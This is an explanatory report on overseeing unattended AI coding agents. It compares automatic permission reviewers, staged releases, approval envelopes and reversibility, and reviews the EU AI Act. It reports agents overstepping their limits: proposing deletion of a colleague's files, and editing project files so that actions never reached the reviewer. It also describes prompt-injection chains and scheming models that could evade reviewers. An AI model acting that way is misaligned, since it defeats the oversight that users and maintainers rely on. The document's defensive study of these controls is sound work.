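The first column counts only dangerous actions, and the overnight agent may go weeks without attempting one. A company that runs hundreds of agents could reach ten much sooner.

A reviewer that wrongly reads "clean up" as permission once will probably do so again, so it is more likely that either several actions get through or none do than if its errors were independent. The average number that get through is 1.7 out of ten in both cases.

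An automatic reviewer may also allow an action it previously refused, so an agent may succeed by repeating the action. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, under the same user requests. The reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Tests with unclear permission

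Outside researchers found much higher miss rates on tasks that didn't state what the agent was allowed to touch. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 such tasks in software operations. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the reviewer, because the agent carried them out by editing files inside the project. For instance, when the usual clean-up command wasn't available, agents edited the file that recorded which items existed. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, auto mode missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%.

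Yang and colleagues used the same tasks later in 2026 to test Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a similar agent called Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's and the automatic reviewer approved. During the original runs, the three reviewers missed 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions.

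For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the restriction that made them unauthorised appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. The reviewer could only guess. Switching to a stronger model didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. (With Claude Code, misses fell only because the stronger model refused to do the slower check, and Claude Code treats that as a block.)

The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the reviewers assess the same actions again.

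| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, with the limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The same sentence also improved the agents. In 384 complete reruns, no agent proposed an unauthorised action, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

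The researchers derived these sentences from the answer key, so nothing was missing. Real maintainers would sometimes leave something out, but the overnight agent's maintainers could easily write that it may delete only branches whose names begin with `nightly/`. During a long run, Claude Code may condense the conversation and lose such a sentence, so Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold.

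### Commands that hide what they do

An automatic reviewer that reads only the command, like a person shown only `python3 setup.py`, cannot tell what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes whatever the project's build file specifies, whether that is a folder of temporary files or the source code and its history.

The proposed alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. A second model receives a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool did something destructive, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper, compared with 35% to 94% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly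 blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic ships. A trial run also doesn't work for a release, because nothing can restore the earlier state once a package has left the machine. A trial run would suit the overnight agent's dependency updates better, since it could reveal that a new version deletes files during installation.

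Willison raises a similar case. A malicious package could contain instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests, using a command that steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop this.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

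Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. We can infer little about the reviewer from this, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode. The test also included only 72 different attacks. If we count each as one trial, the result is consistent with up to about 4% of similar attacks working.

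At least one attack outside that set did work. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a few small trials in which a chain of steps, each reasonable by itself, led to an attacker's code running. A reviewer that judges one action at a time would have trouble noticing such a chain.

### How much unnecessary access a reviewer leaves open

A test attack shows only what happens when the agent attempts something. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead measured what safeguards would permit if the agent asked. They took the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo and generated calls that each task didn't need, such as a payment to an unknown account. They gave each unneeded call $c$ a weight $w(c)$, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action involving money or another person. A safeguard's score is the weighted share of those calls that it allows:

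$$\frac{\sum_{c\,\text{allowed}} w(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}.$$

They compared auto mode with four research systems, all using Claude Sonnet 5 to make decisions. Permission Assistant has a model judge each call, as auto mode does. In the other three, a model writes a policy or plan for the task and ordinary code enforces it.

| Safeguard | Unneeded access left open | Attacks it would allow | Change in harmless tasks completed |
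|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 0.30 | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| Progent | 0.10 | 34 of 609 | 0 points |
| Permission Assistant | 0.08 | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 0.09 | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| AC4A | 0.11 | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |

Auto mode left about three times as much open as the others. A plain list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on how the agent uses them, scores 0.36, which is not much worse. But auto mode reduced the number of completed tasks far less than most of the alternatives did.

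Progent did better on every measure in the table. It writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and updates the list as results arrive. The comparison is rough, because the safeguards were tested with different agents and auto mode's score covers only the calls its agent attempted. Still, it suggests that tighter limits don't have to make an agent less useful.

### How auto mode became the default

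Auto mode began as a research preview for teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic justified the change partly with its study of 1,053 testers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The default now covers every plan, but only for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. According to Anthropic, an unattended run in the latest versions starts in manual mode unless someone has chosen another mode, and Claude Code then refuses any call that needs approval. The overnight agent therefore has no automatic reviewer until its maintainers turn one on.

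### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, released in April 2026, reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox, such as a blocked network connection or an edit outside the permitted folders. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| Codex stays inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approves a request to go outside it | 713 |
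| The reviewer refuses, and Codex finds a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer refuses, and Codex stops to ask the user | 3 |

Of the 720 requests that would have interrupted a person without the reviewer, only three did. In an overnight run, those three would be the only ones left to answer in the morning.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the tools' results, both of which Anthropic withholds from its own reviewer, and it can run read-only checks. This helps it identify what an action would affect, but also gives a hijacked agent more opportunity to mislead it. Codex ends its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The reviewer works only when Codex is set to ask for approval, so a team that sets the approval policy to "never" gets no automatic review.

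Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer caught, on three sets of tests:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injections | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The first two sets are artificial, so the 9.7% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% on real actions. In the third, a run counts as a success if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching each one. The prompt-injection figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the extra misses not very serious.

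In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% with full access. The sandbox and reviewer together therefore stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

OpenAI explains that the reviewer may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. It is less strict about smaller risks. Yang and colleagues found that, even when the request stated the limits, the reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always on the grounds that they were limited or reversible.

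Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and their own testers misled it into approving commands. They add that it isn't meant to stop a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### The choice between people and preventive controls

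An automatic reviewer largely solves the problem of availability. The model can be temporarily unavailable, and Anthropic documents an error message for this, but Claude Code then fails closed. Such an outage is a much smaller problem than 16 hours without a maintainer every weeknight.

Preventive controls are still needed alongside the reviewer, because it may miss any dangerous action that reaches it. Suppose the overnight agent attempts ten dangerous actions over a year and the reviewer misses 17%. If the sandbox and token permissions stop seven of the ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls from 84% to 43%. Without those controls, the maintainers would need a reviewer that misses only about 5% to get the same result, and withholding a permission the agent never uses is probably easier than improving the reviewer that much.

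Companies that rely heavily on auto mode combine fixed bans with the automatic reviewer. Vorwerck reports that at Nuro, where agents run overnight, engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletions, and the reviewer judges the rest. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Willison goes further and wants agents to have no access to tools or data that could cause harm.

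If too many routine actions require review, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox first, for example by adding one scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

For the library, a reviewer is most useful for actions that the agent sometimes needs and that a maintainer can reverse in the morning, such as closing an issue or deleting one of the agent's own branches. Having a reviewer is a poor reason to restore the agent's permission to publish, because a single bad release that it missed would reach every user. A reviewer could also allow an urgent security fix that a fixed rule would block, but these tests measure whether it recognises dangerous or unauthorised actions, not whether it can tell a good fix from a bad one.

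## Moving the human decision to before or after the run

A maintainer who will be asleep when a release runs at 02:50 can set conditions for it the evening before, or inspect the finished package the next morning before anyone can install it. Either way, the maintainer makes the decision while awake and with time to think.

### Approving a campaign in advance

A chemistry group in Toronto tried advance approval on real equipment. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that operated a measuring instrument during a search for the best way to make an organic dye. People prepared 28 small reaction wells by hand. The agent then submitted wells for measurement, interpreted the results and ranked the reaction conditions.

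Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approved them once. They covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells the agent could use. Such limits form an approved envelope within which the agent can act without asking again. The researcher also had an emergency stop and a separate switch to enable the agent.

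The agent could not send commands to the instrument. It sent requests, and ordinary software checked each one against the envelope, confirmed that the sample existed and reserved the instrument. The instrument's own computer then checked the method against an approved list. If a check failed, the agent received an error message and could try something else.

The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It made 465 tool calls over the campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. It refused one because the researcher hadn't yet enabled the agent, and two because the agent tried to create a campaign that already existed. The other nine involved repeated requests or a busy instrument.

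None of the 12 was an attempt to use a forbidden method or exceed the injection budget. The campaign therefore shows that an agent can do useful work inside an envelope, but it provides much less evidence about whether the envelope would contain an agent that tried to leave it. Nobody tested the emergency stop either.

The envelope changed once, about 20 minutes after the researcher approved it, when they asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The agent used exactly 20 injections, so it stayed within the original limit. Even so, an envelope is a reliable limit only if the team controls who can edit it, and people are likely to bypass the approval step if there is no proper way to amend an envelope.

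The budget may also affect an agent's performance. Liu and colleagues reran the agent on a simulator that returned the stored measurements. It typically found the best well at about its seventh injection, but when it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at the 21st. Liu and colleagues ran the largest budget only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

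An envelope for the overnight agent might allow it to update packages already in the manifest, open three change requests and spend $20 on model use, all before 06:00. Many of these limits resemble the workflow settings described earlier, but those settings apply every night until someone changes them, while an envelope covers one task and then expires.

### Permission to buy while the buyer is away

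Online shopping raises the same problem, because a good offer may appear when the buyer is asleep. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by agents. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000.

The agent first states its interpretation of the user's request. The user confirms this on a screen that no language model controls and signs two "open" mandates. One, for the merchant, lists what the agent may buy. The other, for the payment side, sets how much it may spend and from which accounts. Both specify the agent's public key, so another program can't use them.

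When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs a description of the exact order. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The merchant and the company that holds the payment details then use ordinary code to check that the order meets the user's conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

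In the laboratory, the organisation that ran the agent also enforced its limits. With AP2, other companies do the checking, so a hijacked shopping agent can't switch the checks off. But the specification makes the agent responsible for not reusing an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. Since the specification also treats the agent as a potential attacker, a payment company would do well to enforce that rule itself.

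The conditions also have to be checkable by code. A limit of $1,000 is easy to check, but "near the main stage" has to become something like a list of seating sections. If the merchant isn't sure it can meet the request, it can require the user to come back and confirm, and the purchase then has to wait until they do.

The library's maintainers could use a similar permission for urgent security fixes. Before going to bed, they might allow one release before 09:00 if it only replaces a dependency with the version named in a published security advisory and passes every test. A fixed script in the release job could check these conditions. The script couldn't detect a malicious replacement version, so some risk would remain, but much less than if the agent could publish anything.

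### Holding a finished release

A change request waits for a maintainer, but a package normally becomes available as soon as a job publishes it. npm made staged publishing generally available on 22 May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). With this option, the release job uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity in addition to a password.

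Uploading to the queue doesn't require 2FA, so an unattended job can do it. npm explains that automated publishing previously had no convenient way to stop and ask a person for 2FA. Staging lets the maintainer complete 2FA later, when they are available.

The overnight release job could therefore stage version 4.2.0 at 03:00 and finish normally. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can download the staged package and inspect it before approving or rejecting it. This is an advantage over GitHub's protected environments, where the reviewer approves a job that has not run yet.

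The maintainers also need to block direct publishing. With trusted publishing, npm accepts proof of identity from a particular workflow instead of a stored token. The maintainers can limit that workflow to staging, so that npm rejects its attempts to publish directly. They should also revoke any older token that can publish without 2FA, because a thief could use it to skip the staging queue, much as someone used Cline's surviving token.

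npm is gradually introducing a way to approve up to 100 packages with one confirmation and one 2FA challenge. This will save time for projects with many packages, but it also makes it easy to approve 100 releases without looking at them. If some approvals in a batch fail, npm doesn't reverse the ones that succeeded, so a set of packages that depend on each other could be only partly published.

### Making actions reversible

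When an action takes effect immediately, later review is useful only if someone can still undo it. Besanson compares waiting times with the reversibility window, which is partly a design choice. If reviewers can't answer faster, a team can often lengthen the window.

One way is to keep backups. If the last backup was at midnight and the agent destroys a database at 02:50, restoring it loses almost three hours of other people's changes. A copy made just before the agent starts at 02:30 would reduce that to 20 minutes. The backups must be stored where the agent's credentials don't give it access, or the agent could destroy them too.

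With delayed deletion, the system hides an item at once but erases it only after a set period. That period must be longer than the longest stretch when nobody checks the system. A 24-hour delay is too short if the agent deletes something on Friday night and the maintainers return on Monday. A week covers an ordinary weekend, and 30 days covers most holidays. The agent must not be able to shorten the period or permanently erase the hidden items itself.

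Rollback returns a system to an earlier version. Podala Narasimha recommends giving agents a "propose" tool as an alternative to every tool that changes something directly, so that most changes go through change requests and leave a history of versions to return to. The same design lets operators roll back an agent's long-term memory, because an injected instruction saved there could influence later runs. But rolling back a program doesn't undo what it already did. If a faulty version charged customers twice, someone still has to refund them.

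| Action | Version that is easier to undo | What a person can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a branch | Archive it and erase it after 30 days | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
| Alter a database | Copy it first | Later changes by other people, which a restore loses |
| Publish a release | Stage it for approval | Installations after approval |
| Send an email | Save it as a draft | Anything the recipient does after a person sends it |
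| Reveal private data | None | The recipient's knowledge of it |

Leaks are the clearest case where later review doesn't help. A maintainer can revoke a leaked password, but that doesn't reverse what a thief has already done with it, and nobody can make a customer's medical history or a report of an unfixed vulnerability secret again. In Podala Narasimha's design, the tools therefore hold the credentials and never return them to the agent. Even then, any private data the agent reads normally goes to the company that runs its model, so the team has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

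### Assigning a control to each action

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for deciding where each control belongs. The team first writes the control as a list of seven items:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle.$$

Here $a$ is who acts, $x$ is the kind of action, $r$ is the resource it affects, $\phi$ is the condition, $\delta$ is the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), $\epsilon$ is the record the control must leave, and $o$ is the person or group responsible. For the library, the overnight agent ($a$) may publish ($x$) to npm ($r$) only if a maintainer has approved the package ($\phi$). Otherwise the system refuses ($\delta$) and logs the attempt ($\epsilon$). The release manager is responsible for the rule ($o$).

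A control is a good candidate for enforcement during the run if it passes four tests:

1. The system can observe the relevant event before it happens.
2. The rule is clear enough to give a definite answer.
3. The work can tolerate the interruption.
4. Review afterwards would be too late.

Applied to the overnight agent, the tests give roughly these results:

| Rule | Observable beforehand | Clear rule | Tolerable interruption | Too late afterwards | Best place for the control |
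|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only listed addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed rule during the run |
| Publish only what a maintainer has approved | Yes | Yes | Not if the job must wait all night | Yes | Staged release |
| Apply the right label | Yes | No | Yes | No | Review in the morning |
| Keep supporting systems that users need | Partly | No | Yes | Not before the change is merged | Review of the change request |
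| Reveal nothing about private security reports | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No access to the reports |

The last row is the hardest kind of case because no clear rule exists and review after the run would come too late. Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. At night that person is absent, so the maintainers should remove the agent's access instead.

Koch also considers an agent that buys supplies for a company. Rules that limit orders to approved vendors or require human approval for purchases above €5,000 are suitable for enforcement during the run. No simple check can determine whether supplier rankings are fair, so Koch assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions instead. Koch has not tested the proposed method on real deployments, and two teams could easily score the same rule differently.

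Podala Narasimha offers something quicker to apply, a table that sets the level of control by the kind of action and where it happens.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose (change request or simulated change) | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, and a person reviews and merges |
| Act (change something directly) | Automatic | Notify a person | Human approval |
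| Destroy (delete) | Human approval | Human approval | Forbidden |

Three of the twelve cells require a person during the run, so an unattended agent needs a substitute in each. For direct changes in production, the agent can propose the change instead of making it, or work within limits that a person approved the day before. For deletions in development and staging, delayed deletion is probably enough, and a development environment that the team rebuilds every day may not need even that.

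The top row also needs some care, because reading data can be the first step in leaking it. Podala Narasimha addresses this risk through other controls, such as removing secrets from logs and restricting the network, so a team that copied only the table would miss them. The paper reports no measurements of how well the scheme works.

### What a reviewer is worth

A simple calculation can help decide whether to review an action, make it reversible or forbid it. Suppose that each time an agent takes a certain action, there is a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $0.001 \times 100{,}000 = 100$ dollars per action. If $p$ is the chance of a loss, $L$ its size, $r$ the share of dangerous cases that a reviewer catches, $c$ the cost of the review and $V$ the average value of the action, then allowing the action with review is worth

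$$V - (1-r)pL - c.$$

Forbidding it is worth zero, because the team avoids the loss but gives up $V$. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, which would leave an expected loss of $86.40. Auto mode caught 89%, which would leave $11. If reviews cost nothing and never block a harmless action, the net values are:

| Average value of the action | No review | Person catching 13.6% | Automatic reviewer catching 89% | Action forbidden |
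|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$95 | −$81.40 | −$6 | **$0** |
| $50 | −$50 | −$36.40 | **$39** | $0 |
| $500 | $400 | $413.60 | **$489** | $0 |

Forbidding the action is best if the action is worth less than $11, and using the automatic reviewer is best if it is worth more. If no automatic reviewer is available, human review is worthwhile when it costs less than the $13.60 it saves and the action is worth more than $86.40 plus the cost of the review. At $90 an hour, $13.60 pays for about nine minutes of a person's time.

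Adding a person to the automatic reviewer is harder to justify at these stakes. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Reducing the remaining $11 by the same share would save another 57 cents per action, which pays for 23 seconds of a reviewer's time. A maintainer who tests a finished package in the morning might do better. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of hidden defects. If the maintainer caught the same share of what the automatic reviewer missed, the review would save $4.29, which is less than the $15 cost of a ten-minute review. With a possible loss of $1 million, however, the review would save $42.90 and be well worth doing.

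Skipping review is best when mistakes are cheap. If a wrong label costs $5 to fix and the agent gets 1% of labels wrong, the expected loss is five cents per label, far less than it costs to have a person check each one.

Making actions reversible can reduce the expected loss more than either reviewer. If a backup reduces the loss from $100,000 to $2,000, the expected loss falls from $100 to $2 without any review. A reviewer would have to catch 98% of dangerous actions to achieve the same reduction.

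Averages can mislead a small organisation, though. If 1,000 such actions are independent, the chance of at least one $100,000 loss is about 63% without review, 58% with the person and 10% with the automatic reviewer. A company might accept the 10% risk, but a volunteer project that couldn't survive the loss should probably forbid the action even if it is worth somewhat more than $11.

The result also depends on the probability of loss, which nobody knows precisely. With the automatic reviewer, an action worth $20 gives a net gain of $9 if the chance of loss is 0.1%, but a net loss of $2 if it is 0.2%. An agent that reads strangers' text may face a much higher risk once someone decides to attack it. When the options are close in value, forbidding the action is safer.

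### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, limits built in before a system is sold can count as human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build in oversight measures before sale, identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

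The people responsible for oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to monitor the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, adds a measure very close to a preventive control, saying that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

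Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. (For certain biometric identification systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.) But built-in limits alone probably don't satisfy the article, because people must also be able to intervene. It sets no response time, so it's unclear whether a high-risk agent could run overnight with a stop button if nobody is available to press it.

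These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers.

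A typical build pipeline is very unlikely to be high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure but not software development. The closest is critical infrastructure, which covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities, according to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard. Under the July regulation, a system has no safety function if its only purpose is something like automation, convenience or performance optimisation, which describes the overnight agent well.

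An agent that installs updates directly on the control systems of a power grid might be different. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission thinks a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if safety isn't its purpose. Adding a human approver wouldn't change the classification, because that depends on the system's intended purpose, according to Cuatrecasas's account of the Commission's draft guidelines.
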